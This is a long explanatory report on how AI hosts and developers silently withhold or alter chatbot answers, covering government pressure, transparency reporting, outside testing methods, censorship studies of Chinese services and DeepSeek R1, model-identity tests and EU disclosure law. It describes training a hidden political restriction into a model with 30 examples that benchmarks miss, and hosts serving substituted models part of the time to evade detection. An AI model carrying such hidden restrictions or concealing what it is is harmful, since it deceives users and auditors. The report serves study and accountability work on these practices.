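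A company-wide policy of protecting certain governments would not easily explain Google's results either. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1 percent of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 30 percent about restrictive ones, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Speech laws do not explain every result, since Taiwan is free but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, mainly because of Anthropic's models. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, suggests in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by developers could explain many of the effects, but he stresses that the Board does not know the cause.

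Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton are more willing to attribute differences between models to company decisions. In a chapter of a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), they argue that large commercial models probably learn from similar data, so the differences reflect design choices. That is plausible, but the similarity is an assumption, since developers rarely publish their training data. Their experiment also shows why counting refusals isn't enough. They asked GPT and DeepSeek models for social media posts arguing the "no" side of questions in the news. Neither model refused, but each argued "yes" 22 percent of the time.

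The Board's study can't show how common location filters are, because it used one address and only English. People in Bangkok might have encountered more restrictions.

### Naming the country and the rule

The Oversight Board recommends that companies notify users when a legal restriction, company policy, formal government request or informal pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an output. The notice should identify the jurisdiction and the restriction. A host that filters by location could write: "We withheld this answer because you appear to be in Thailand, where section 112 of the Criminal Code forbids insulting the monarchy." The user then knows which law to look up and that the answer may be available elsewhere.

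The host can send this notice because its own filter applied a known rule. It has no such record for a refusal the model learned in training. The Board received a reply from Gemini 3 Pro that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws". The model generated this explanation itself, so although it resembles the recommended notice, it isn't evidence that Thai law caused the refusal. For learned behaviour, a developer could instead publish refusal rates by country in the model's documentation. Businesses that build on the model could then see the pattern before their users encounter it.

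### What 16 agencies said about their requests

Governments could also disclose their side of these contacts. In 2026 the Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in five countries, according to Board member Asare-Kyei's *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026). The Board asked whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or models' responses, or to have models produce or withhold specific information or promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims. It also asked for the legal basis, data and examples.

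The Board chose Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom partly because reports from social media companies suggested that those countries' governments might be making such requests. None of the agencies supplied the information.

| Agencies | Response |
|---|---|
| All six in Brazil; Germany's Federal Network Agency; three Indian ministries; the UK Home Office and Ofcom | No such information, or no relevant policy |
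| India's Election Commission | Exempt because of commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property; refused again on appeal |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Answering would cost more than the legal limit; no reply after the Board narrowed its request |
| London's Metropolitan Police | No relevant policy; would neither confirm nor deny holding the rest, citing national security and criminal investigations, among other reasons |
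| South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies | No formal response |

Some of the agencies that answered "no information" may never have contacted an AI company. But an agency could also give that answer if an official had telephoned a company and nobody had kept a note. The Election Commission instead cited trade secrets, which suggests that it has documents to withhold. But an agency can claim an exemption without searching its files, so this is weak evidence that the commission made any demand.

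### What the companies publish

AI companies' reports on government requests mostly cover user data, and their wording can mislead. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 "content requests" for the first half of 2026, which are demands to hand over what users and the model wrote, not to change it. The page also lists 620 requests for other account data and 28 emergency requests, but no count of demands to remove or alter outputs.

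OpenAI's policy (OpenAI, 2026) requires government demands to be made in writing, from an official government email address, with the legal basis and enough detail to identify the content. OpenAI then considers its own terms, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights. The requirement to identify the content suits a shared chat or a custom chatbot better than an answer the model has not yet written.

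The policy promises less notice to users whose answers are changed than to users whose data a government requests. OpenAI says it notifies users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances. For content, it only reserves the right to notify them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists actions the company may take, such as restricting accounts and blocking search results, but does not mention withholding or changing a model's answer.

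OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* comes closer to a count, stating that OpenAI received no orders from EU member states in 2025, either to act against illegal content or to provide information. The report covers ChatGPT but not the API, and counts only legally binding orders under two articles of the Act. The injunction over song lyrics that the Munich court granted GEMA in November 2025 evidently was not counted, so the zero doesn't mean that no European authority told OpenAI to change an output.

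Anthropic publishes less on this point. Its hub (Anthropic, 2026), updated in July, describes legal requests only as requests for data. Anthropic counted two requests for content and 20 for other data in the second half of 2025. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act.

Google has much more experience counting removals. Its *Government requests to remove content* gives figures for each six-month period, with the product, reason and outcome. Google's *What is a content removal request?* defines ten types of requester, including police and officials acting on their own behalf, and has a category for complaints about criticism of the government. Maynard, in *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, counts 42 products in the data, including Search, YouTube and Maps. Neither Google's introduction to the figures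 nor Maynard's guide specifies whether the data include Gemini's answers.

Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* refers to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but not to Meta's AI assistant. Meta's *Case studies* report that in August 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security asked the company to adjust the algorithms of Threads. This resembles a demand to change an AI model, because the ministry asked Meta to change how a system behaves rather than to remove one post.

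| Company | Published about demands to change or remove content | Gap for AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A policy, and a count of binding EU orders | No worldwide count; the EU count omits the API |
| Anthropic | An EU report on some Claude.ai features | Government request reports cover only data |
| Google | Detailed worldwide counts | Unclear whether Gemini is included |
| Meta | An assessment process and case studies | Process described for social networks only |

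AI hosts should publish the number of government demands separately from the number of answers those demands affect. One order to filter a topic might affect 60 answers a day, while another might affect none. Hosts should also list the countries in which they applied each rule.

### Recording informal pressure

Governments sometimes use informal pressure instead of orders. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on technology and human rights, distinguishes "diffuse and informal" interventions from laws, investment and government purchasing. In 2025, for example, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent a letter objecting to a chatbot's unfavourable ranking of Donald Trump on antisemitism. Bailey didn't sue, but FIRE, a free speech group, says the threat no doubt put pressure on the company to revise its answers. That's a reasonable guess, though even a change soon after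 the letter wouldn't prove that the letter caused it. The federal government, by contrast, has objected to state laws that would make companies alter outputs.

The effects of informal government requests are easy to overlook in the statistics. Suppose an official emails the invented host about a topic, and the host responds by making its safety classifier stricter, which blocks another 200 answers a day. The host counts all 200 as safety blocks, so its regional count stays at 60.

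Automattic's *Government takedown demands* counts removals made under the company's own policies as well as those made solely because of a government demand. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, received 171 demands in the first half of 2025. It removed content for breaking its own policies in 85 percent of cases and solely because of the demand in 4 percent. If it reported only the second group, readers would learn of about seven cases and miss about 145 others that also began with a government demand.

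An AI host can do the same by adding a "prompted by" field to each rule's record, separate from the legal basis. The legal basis might be "own policy" and the prompt "email from a regulator, 4 May 2026". For each contact, the host should note the date, the agency, what the agency asked for, whether it cited a legal power or made a threat, and what the host changed afterwards. If a request comes by telephone, staff can ask for it in writing and log the call even if no written version arrives.

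Staff may write that they would have made the change anyway, but an auditor can see from the dates that a rule appeared two days after a meeting. Publishing every contact immediately could discourage officials from passing on real warnings, such as news of a planned attack. The host could instead release the agency, topic and result after six months, without the official's name.

### Orders that forbid disclosure

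Some orders prohibit the host from discussing them or even revealing that they exist. Google classifies these as suppression orders. It reports receiving forged court orders, so a host should verify a secret order with the court before obeying it. Google shares information about court orders with the Lumen archive, but leaves out the order itself if it is confidential.

To disclose altered outputs, hosts could adapt two methods that companies use to report government requests for user data. One is to notify users once the law allows it. OpenAI promises to do this after disclosing a user's data, for example when a nondisclosure order expires. The other is to publish a range after a delay. Anthropic reports US national security requests a year late and gives the number for 2024 as 0–99. That range protects investigations, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic received any requests.

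A host that receives a secret order could write the full record at once and restrict access to it, because staff who reconstruct the facts years later will get some of them wrong. The record would list exactly what the order forbids the host to reveal, since an order may protect the requester's identity without prohibiting a count. The host would publish whatever is still allowed, perhaps only a range, and set a date to check whether the restriction has ended. If the order has no expiry date, the host can ask the court each year to lift or narrow the secrecy.

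Once the restriction ends, the host publishes the jurisdiction, the rule, the dates and the number of answers affected, and corrects its earlier totals. It can notify affected users only if it still knows who they were, which may mean keeping identifying data that it would otherwise delete. A public entry doesn't require keeping that data, but few affected users will read it.

Until then, the host may have to give users a vague message, but it shouldn't invent a reason. If it labels a secret government block "safety" or "network error", the false reason also enters the app maker's records, and may stay there even after the host issues a correction.

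## Testing from outside whether the model or the host withheld an answer

When a host gives no reason, or a false reason, for a missing answer, outsiders can still investigate by repeating the prompt, reading the status fields, comparing the text on the page with the text that reached the browser, and trying another host. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers set during training), they can also run the same model on their own machine. Each step rules out only some explanations.

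| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt in new chats, along with harmless prompts | Whether the failure is steady, occasional or an outage | Whether the model or a filter causes a failure that comes and goes |
| Read status fields and error codes | That a filter acted, if the host reports it | Silent filters, and often which company's filter acted |
| Compare the page with the network traffic | Text that the host sent and then hid | Anything the host changed before sending |
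| Send the same prompts to another host | That the two hosts' systems behave differently | Which host changed something, and how |
| Run the same weights privately | What the model does with no host involved | Whether the host really runs those weights |

The last step gives the best evidence, but it is impossible for models whose developers keep the weights to themselves.

### Repeating the prompt

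If a filter blocks the answer to a prompt 30 percent of the time, someone who asks once has a 70 percent chance of missing the block. The chance of missing it five times in a row is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent, so five tries have about an 83 percent chance of revealing it. Nine tries raise that to 96 percent. Each try should start a new chat, because earlier questions can affect the answer.

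A few tries without a block cannot rule out a filter. Five such tries are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a filter that blocks the answer 45 percent of the time.

Everyday prompts are a poor way to look for blocks. The invented host alters three answers in a thousand, so a tester would need about 1,000 typical prompts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one intervention. For the same chance of seeing one of the 60 daily blocks under regional orders, the tester would need about 100,000 prompts. Testers therefore choose prompts that are likely to trigger a filter, so the block rates they find don't apply to ordinary use.

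Repetition can also distinguish a filter from an outage. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five models label 6,675 prompts, most of them requests for malicious software, as requests for either working code or information. They reached one of the models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, through OpenRouter, a router that passed the requests to the host OpenInference. Requests to this model produced 131 errors, of which 8 went away on retrying and 123 came back every time. Harmless requests such as "Say OK" worked during the same period with the same account and model.

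Young and Moody concluded that a filter was rejecting the prompts before the model received them, because an outage or a usage limit would have stopped the harmless requests too. The distribution of errors supports this conclusion, since 115 of the 123 came from a single collection of explicitly harmful prompts. The model only had to label those prompts, not carry them out, but the filter evidently reacted to their text anyway. Without the retries and the harmless controls, the errors would have made the model look unreliable.

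Testers can also repeat prompts over months to find out when behaviour changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. The system uses the same version of each page every time, so edits to Wikipedia can't change the results. The models refused between 1.2 and 3.9 percent of the requests. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing pages about medication abortion.

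A journalist can use those dates to ask OpenAI what it changed. But the refusal rates combine error codes with refusals in ordinary words, so a rise doesn't show whether OpenAI altered a filter or the model. A reader has to open the individual responses on the project's website to tell the error codes from the worded refusals.

### Reading the status fields

An explicit filter code is good evidence that a filter acted, because the host has little reason to invent one. The absence of a code is much weaker evidence that no filter acted. On the DeepSeek and Kimi chat sites, Ablove and colleagues found filter codes inside responses whose HTTP status was 200, the code for success. Anyone who logged only the HTTP status would have recorded those blocks as successful answers. Qwen's responses were more informative, rejecting some queries with status 400 and indicating whether the input or the output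 had failed inspection.

Some error codes are misleading. DeepSeek's API returns the message "Content Exists Risk" but labels the error an invalid request, even when the request is correctly formatted, so a programmer might look for a bug. Dai and colleagues also got an error from GPT-5 about limited access "for safety reasons" that OpenAI's API documentation didn't list. GPT-4.1 never returned such an error and declined only in the text of its replies.

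Two of the Chinese services sent no explicit error. Doubao delivered a fixed apology as if it were an ordinary answer, and a pop-up suggested changing the subject. Ablove and colleagues identified these blocks by looking for the apology and the pop-up together. They also found that every block carried one of four numeric risk tags in the traffic. Baidu-Chat's traffic included a field called "isSafe", which normally held 0 or 1 but held 2 when the pop-up appeared. An outsider can find such patterns, but the host can rename the fields at any time.

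### What five Chinese services sent and then hid

The most detailed outside test so far compares what services sent with what they displayed. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on information controls in China, they compiled 80 potentially sensitive questions. They wrote each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries.

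The researchers' software typed each query into a new chat, pausing between keystrokes as a person would, and saved the text that appeared on the page. Meanwhile, they decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the service. If the traffic contained an answer that the page did not, the service had sent the answer and then hidden it. The researchers ran every query five times on each service.

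| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total blocked (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

These totals count every query that a service blocked at least once, so they depend on the number of runs. Baidu-Chat blocked 504 of its 1,200 tests, or an average of about 101 queries per run, but not always the same ones, so the total over five runs was 186. DeepSeek blocked an average of about 46 queries per run and 88 overall. Asking each question only once would have found about half as many blocked queries on either service.

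Input blocks hardly varied between runs, and DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked the same inputs in all five. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both kinds of Chinese, along with a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June. They blocked largely different inputs in English. Qwen, for example, blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in Chinese. Testers therefore can't assume that results in one language hold in another.

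Output blocks were much less regular, with only 29 of 349 output-blocked queries blocked in every run. (The 349 exceeds 240 apparently because the researchers counted each service separately.) An output filter checks the model's answer, and the model words its answer differently each time. The most consistent blocks came from questions that force a sensitive phrase into the answer. "Who is the leader of China?" nearly always leads to the name Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek blocked the answer in at least four of the five runs in each language.

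The hidden answers were often nearly complete. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the answers a filter stopped were on average almost as long as those that got through, while on Kimi they were noticeably shorter. In one case, Qwen sent a full answer naming Xi, then replaced it on the page with a message about a connection problem and a content warning. Baidu-Chat sent complete answers but displayed only part of them, sometimes just a word or two. The researchers ruled out a slow browser as the cause because the same queries repeatedly produced the same result.

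Every service could run a web search before answering or skip it, and three of them sometimes blocked the answer after the search results had reached the browser. DeepSeek answered 22 percent of queries when it completed a search and 88 percent when it skipped one. Searching may not have caused the lower rate, since DeepSeek may have searched more often for sensitive topics. But a tester who compares two services should at least use the same search setting on both.

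Qwen and Baidu-Chat also displayed some warnings while leaving the answer on the page. Counting every pop-up as a block would wrongly include these cases, in which the user received the whole text.

Comparing the page with the traffic works only if the host sends text before removing it. The two match both when the host deletes a sentence on its own server and when the model itself avoids the subject. Qwen was asked five times in simplified Chinese why China's former foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed. In one run it described a normal rotation of officials, and in the other four it cited the official explanation and reports of an affair. Ablove and colleagues attribute the odd answer to training, which is plausible, but the traffic alone can't rule out a change on Alibaba's server.

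The study may not describe what people in China see. In February 2025 the researchers ran similar tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same kinds of blocks, but they did not test from mainland China, where the legal duty applies. The services have also changed several times since then.

### What remains when DeepSeek R1 runs without a host

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anyone with enough hardware can run it without a filter. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 still avoids many questions about Chinese politics, so in those cases the cause must be in the weights.

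The researchers took topics from an archive of articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded questions that any of three other models flagged as harmful, so that ordinary safety refusals wouldn't count. They kept the 10,030 remaining questions that R1 evaded.

The researchers selected only prompts that had been evaded, so that number is the size of their collection, not an evasion rate. To measure a rate, they wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 topics. R1 evaded all 30 questions on 66 topics and more than 90 percent of the questions on 86 topics. The rate was lowest for the Great Leap Forward, at 67 percent.

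In nearly all the evasive responses, R1 skipped its reasoning, and in 97.3 percent of them it then produced a stock passage favourable to China. Only 2.7 percent were refusals, so software that searches for phrases such as "I can't" would have missed almost all the evasive responses.

The refusals also show why wording is poor evidence of a filter. One of R1's standard replies begins "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question". R1 generates this sentence from its weights, although it reads like a fixed message attached to a filter. Ablove and colleagues recorded the same sentence 36 times on DeepSeek's chat site and classified it as the model's own refusal. Intermittent answers aren't a sign of a filter either, because queries that led to such refusals on the chat sites did so in about three out of five runs on average.

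Other DeepSeek models behaved differently on the 10,030 prompts. Naseh and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's cloud, where it evaded about 13 percent of them. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs evaded at most 0.3 percent. All six have "R1" in their names, so a host that offered one simply as "R1" would seem to have removed the censorship when it had only supplied a smaller model.

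To test how much training it takes to produce this behaviour, the team added 30 evasive answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples for another model. The model then evaded 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more evasive on other Chinese topics, while its mathematics and science scores barely changed. A developer can therefore train a political restriction into the weights with very little data, and ordinary benchmarks would not reveal it.

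When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 evaded 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. These figures are harder to interpret because the team had chosen prompts that R1 evaded in English. That selection made the English rate 100 percent, so some decline in other languages was likely in any case.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) studied the same model through DeepSeek's own API. In February and March 2025 they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that censors had suppressed. Twelve requests produced no answer; four returned the "Content Exists Risk" error and eight returned an empty reply. In another 72 cases, R1's reasoning discussed the topic, but the final answer contained none of the words in the topic's name. None of this happened with 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

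The four errors are clearly blocks by the host. The 72 evasive answers are ambiguous. R1 may have learned in training to drop the subject, or DeepSeek may have intervened between the reasoning and the answer. In the evasions reported in *R1dacted*, R1 usually skipped the reasoning altogether, so the different pattern here is a reason to suspect the host. But the prompts and settings were different too, and the word count would also misclassify an on-topic answer that used synonyms as evasive. Running the same 646 prompts on R1's published weights would do much to settle whether the model or the host was responsible.

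On DeepSeek's own service, both the model and the host may withhold an answer. If the host removed its filter, the user would receive the model's raw output, which could still be a stock passage about national unity.

### Twenty refusals against five

Suppose a tester sends 50 prompts to a host and the same 50 to a private copy of the model. The host returns 20 refusals and the private copy returns 5. If both systems refused at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 tests (Fisher's exact test). The estimated difference in refusal rates is 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 14 to 46.

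This calculation treats the 50 results on each side as independent. If the tester used ten prompts five times each, the results are clustered by prompt and the evidence is weaker than it appears. The simplest remedy is to use 50 different prompts. The tester can then compare the two systems prompt by prompt, which usually makes the test more sensitive.

A result like this is strong evidence that the host runs a different system from the private copy. It doesn't prove that the host has a filter. All of the following could produce the same 20 refusals:

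- a filter that replaces answers with a message worded like a refusal
- hidden instructions that tell the model to be cautious
- another version of the model, or a fallback to a different one
- weights that the host has rounded to save memory, known as quantisation
- different settings for how randomly the model picks its words

Only the filter acts on a finished raw output, so in the other cases there may be no suppressed answer for the host to disclose. The private copy could also be the source of the difference, for instance if the tester set it up with the wrong prompt format.

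The tester can narrow the list of possible causes by removing one at a time, as the Oversight Board did when it switched off the cloud hosts' optional filters. Customers can switch off only the filters that the host lets them control. For other filters, the tester can check whether the host's answers to harmless questions also differ.

### Is the host running the model it names?

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a mismatch between two answers doesn't show that they came from different models. Statistical tests of model identity therefore compare collections of answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) collected several answers to each prompt from an API and several from the published weights. Their test measures how similar the texts are within each collection and between the two. If the API's answers resemble one another more than they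 resemble those from the published weights, the API is probably serving something other than the published model.

The test detected a range of alterations, such as quantisation and further training, with a median probability of 77 percent when it used an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's weights. A host may round the weights for speed and regard the result as the same model, so a difference doesn't prove that the company cheated.

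For closed models, the tester has no weights to compare with and must use the developer's own API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this method to test unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and about 46 percent of its identity checks failed.

A host can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this weakness of text-based tests. In the earlier example, the host refused 40 percent of prompts and the reference copy refused 10 percent. If the host sent a tenth of its traffic to the more cautious system, its overall refusal rate would be 13 percent. A tester would then have to send the host and the reference copy about 1,800 prompts each, instead of about 30, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

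Identity tests and refusal tests work best together because filters seldom act on harmless prompts. A host can pass an identity test that uses harmless prompts and still block answers on one subject.

| Answers to harmless prompts | Answers to sensitive prompts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | No intervention large enough for the test to find |
| Match | Differ | A filter or hidden instruction about that subject |
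| Differ | Match | Rounded weights, other settings or another version |
| Differ | Differ | A different model or settings, perhaps with a filter as well |

A match in the first column means only that the test found no difference, and a small sample can easily miss a real one. The tester should also record the date, the host and the exact model name. For three of the five models that Young and Moody used, the host could update the version without notice, so a test repeated a month later might be run on a different model. Attestation could provide better evidence of what is running, but only with the host's cooperation.

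### When filters end up in research results

Researchers who want to measure a model often reach it through a host, so an unnoticed filter can change their findings. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) tested 25 models on logic puzzles hidden in old letters, receipts and logbooks. A content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, and another attempt failed in transit. The 14 answers that got through scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for recovering the facts of the puzzle, but the model's average score over all 600 attempts was 0.02, the lowest of the 25.

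| Model | Blocked by a filter | Failed in transit | Answered | Score over all 600 | Approximate score when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 1 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 206 | 1 | 393 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 0 | 424 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 157 | 443 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The last column divides the overall score by the share of attempts that the model answered. By that measure, Claude Fable 5 would rise from 23rd place to near the top. But this score can also mislead, because filters don't block at random. For Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but let through many of those written in prose, so its 0.81 doesn't measure how well it solves the formal ones. Eisner treats the overall scores of heavily filtered models as lower bounds and lists blocks separately from connection failures. Without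 that separation, Kimi K3's 157 lost connections would look much like Claude Opus 5's 176 blocks.

Other researchers have counted blocks by the host as refusals by the model. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models hosted on Microsoft's cloud what they would refuse, then checked whether they did. Microsoft's filter rejected the prompt "How do I hunt down a human?" before o4-mini could respond, but the study recorded this as a refusal by o4-mini.

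This matters because the study measures whether a model follows its own stated rules. If o4-mini's stated rule is to refuse such requests and the filter blocks one first, the study counts the model as consistent even though it did nothing. o4-mini had the highest consistency score of the four models, 0.80 against 0.55 for the runner-up, and the filter may account for some of that lead. Mittal marked the blocked cases in the data, so the score can be recalculated without them.

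In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether posts on the social network Bluesky were rude, intolerant or threatening. If a host's filter rejected a post, they recorded the model's answer as "yes", reasoning that the filter and the task had the same aim.

| Model and host | Rude | Intolerant | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Microsoft's cloud | 136 | 130 | 255 |
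| GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud | 138 | 135 | 324 |
| Grok 4 on Microsoft's cloud | 138 | 134 | 279 |
| Gemini on Google's cloud | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table gives the number of posts that the filters rejected in each test. In the first two columns, three models from two developers have almost the same count, as expected if a shared filter at the host rejected the posts. The counts for threats vary more, so the filter may not have treated the three models identically.

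The paper compares these proprietary models with open-weight ones, two of which the team ran on its own hardware. For hundreds of posts, it was therefore comparing an open-weight model with Microsoft's filter. Counting blocks as "yes" makes a proprietary model look better at catching threats when the filter is right, and more prone to false alarms when it is wrong. Chou and colleagues published the counts, so readers can see how large the problem is. To find out what GPT-5 would have answered, someone would have to resend the same posts using a host or settings that let them reach the model.

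## What European Union law requires hosts to disclose

Four bodies of European Union law bear on whether a host must disclose that it altered a model's answer: the Digital Services Act, the AI Act, data protection law and consumer law. Lawmakers didn't write any of them with altered answers in mind, and none explicitly requires a host to tell a user when a filter has changed the text.

One of the invented host's 240 daily name blocks can serve as a test case. A subscriber in Lyon asks the host's chat app about a bribery case at a building firm, and the model writes ten sentences. Two of them are about Paul Girard, who complained to the host in the spring. A filter deletes those two, and the host shows the subscriber the other eight with no gap or placeholder. Another company trained the model, but the app carries the host's brand.

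### Does the Digital Services Act cover a model's answers?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs intermediary services, which transmit or store information for people it calls "recipients of the service". The DSA's definition of content moderation, quoted in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), covers action against illegal or rule-breaking information "provided by recipients of the service". A social network's user writes the post that the company removes, but an AI host's user writes only the question, and the model generates the answer that the host alters.

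Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) give arguments for and against coverage in *Between search and platform*. They cite Hacker and colleagues against coverage, who point out that users request text but the model produces it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that a service can lose its status as a neutral host by promoting its customers' material, and generating material goes further than promoting it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this argument for outputs.

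Lorente and Gardhouse base their case for coverage on the prompts users write, which the service stores so that users can continue a conversation or return to it later. They argue that using the service amounts to an implicit request for storage, because the chat wouldn't work without it, even if nobody opens a chatbot in order to store questions. Their stronger example is custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build from their own instructions and files and can share with others.

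The argument about prompts is reasonable, but it doesn't help the subscriber in Lyon much, because the host left the question alone and deleted part of the reply, which the subscriber hadn't provided. Even when a host blocks a prompt, the question may stay on the screen. The DSA would fit better if the host removed the prompt from the chat history, closed the account because of it, or took down a custom chatbot that the user had built.

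A host that relies on this distinction may lose its protection from liability. Article 6 protects hosting services from liability for illegal material, but again only for information that a recipient provided. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its output is third-party material. A host that claims the model's text as its own, and therefore says it owes nobody a statement of reasons, can hardly claim this protection when that text defames someone.

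### What users would get if it did

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* arranges its duties in tiers, so a chatbot's category determines what its users can expect.

| Article | Who must comply | What the host would owe |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Terms that describe its restrictions, its moderation tools and any human review |
| 16 | Hosting services | An electronic channel for reporting illegal content, and a decision on each report |
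| 17 | Hosting services | A statement of reasons to the affected user |
| 20 | Online platforms, except small ones | A free complaints system, open for at least six months after a decision |

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act would come closest to solving the problem in Lyon. It requires the host to give affected users a statement of reasons covering what it restricted, the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term it relied on, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. Where relevant, the statement must also give the territory and duration of the restriction. The duty applies only to users whose electronic contact details the host has, which would normally include a subscriber.

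Article 14 requires much less. The host could comply by stating in its terms that it filters some names for legal reasons, and the subscriber still wouldn't know which answers the host had removed text from.

Article 16 is hard to apply to generated answers because a person reporting illegal content has to say exactly where it is, normally with a web address. Girard has no address to give unless somebody shares a conversation by link. Article 20 applies only to services that spread information to the public at a user's request, so it does not cover private chats. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that public custom GPTs meet this condition because any registered user can find and open them.

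The 60 daily blocks under regional orders would fall under Article 9, because Article 17 exempts orders from authorities to act against illegal content. Article 9 requires the host to inform "the recipient of the service concerned" about the order, the reasons for it and its territorial scope. That phrase most naturally means the person who supplied the content, so it is again unclear whether the host must inform someone who only asked a question.

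### ChatGPT's search function

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the strictest tier for search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA). That tier starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put ChatGPT's search users there at 159.1 million. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. These include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and elections.

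It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can respond to queries, including by searching the web. In Stan's example of a local election, a request for the candidates' names should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

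Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its Article 34 risk assessment. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of queries, so one conversation could easily move in and out of the clearly covered part.

The designation doesn't give users a right to know that a filter changed their answer. That right would still depend on Article 17, which binds hosting services, and the final text of the DSA doesn't specify whether search engines are hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are, because they store users' queries. But they also report that the Council, which represents the member states, wanted search engines to fall under the liability rules for caching services. The Commission could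 in theory treat silent filtering as a risk to freedom of expression and press OpenAI to add notices, but this would bind only OpenAI.

The invented host is far too small for this tier. It delivers about 60 million answers a month worldwide. Even if all of them went to the EU, 45 million users would receive an average of only 1.3 answers each a month.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and offers it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses a system in its work. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, the invented host is the provider of its chat app even though another company trained the model. A cloud host that only runs a model for someone else's app is harder to classify, since the app maker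 would normally be its provider.

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. These duties concern whether a machine produced the content, so an answer that a host cuts from ten sentences to eight needs the same mark as the full answer.

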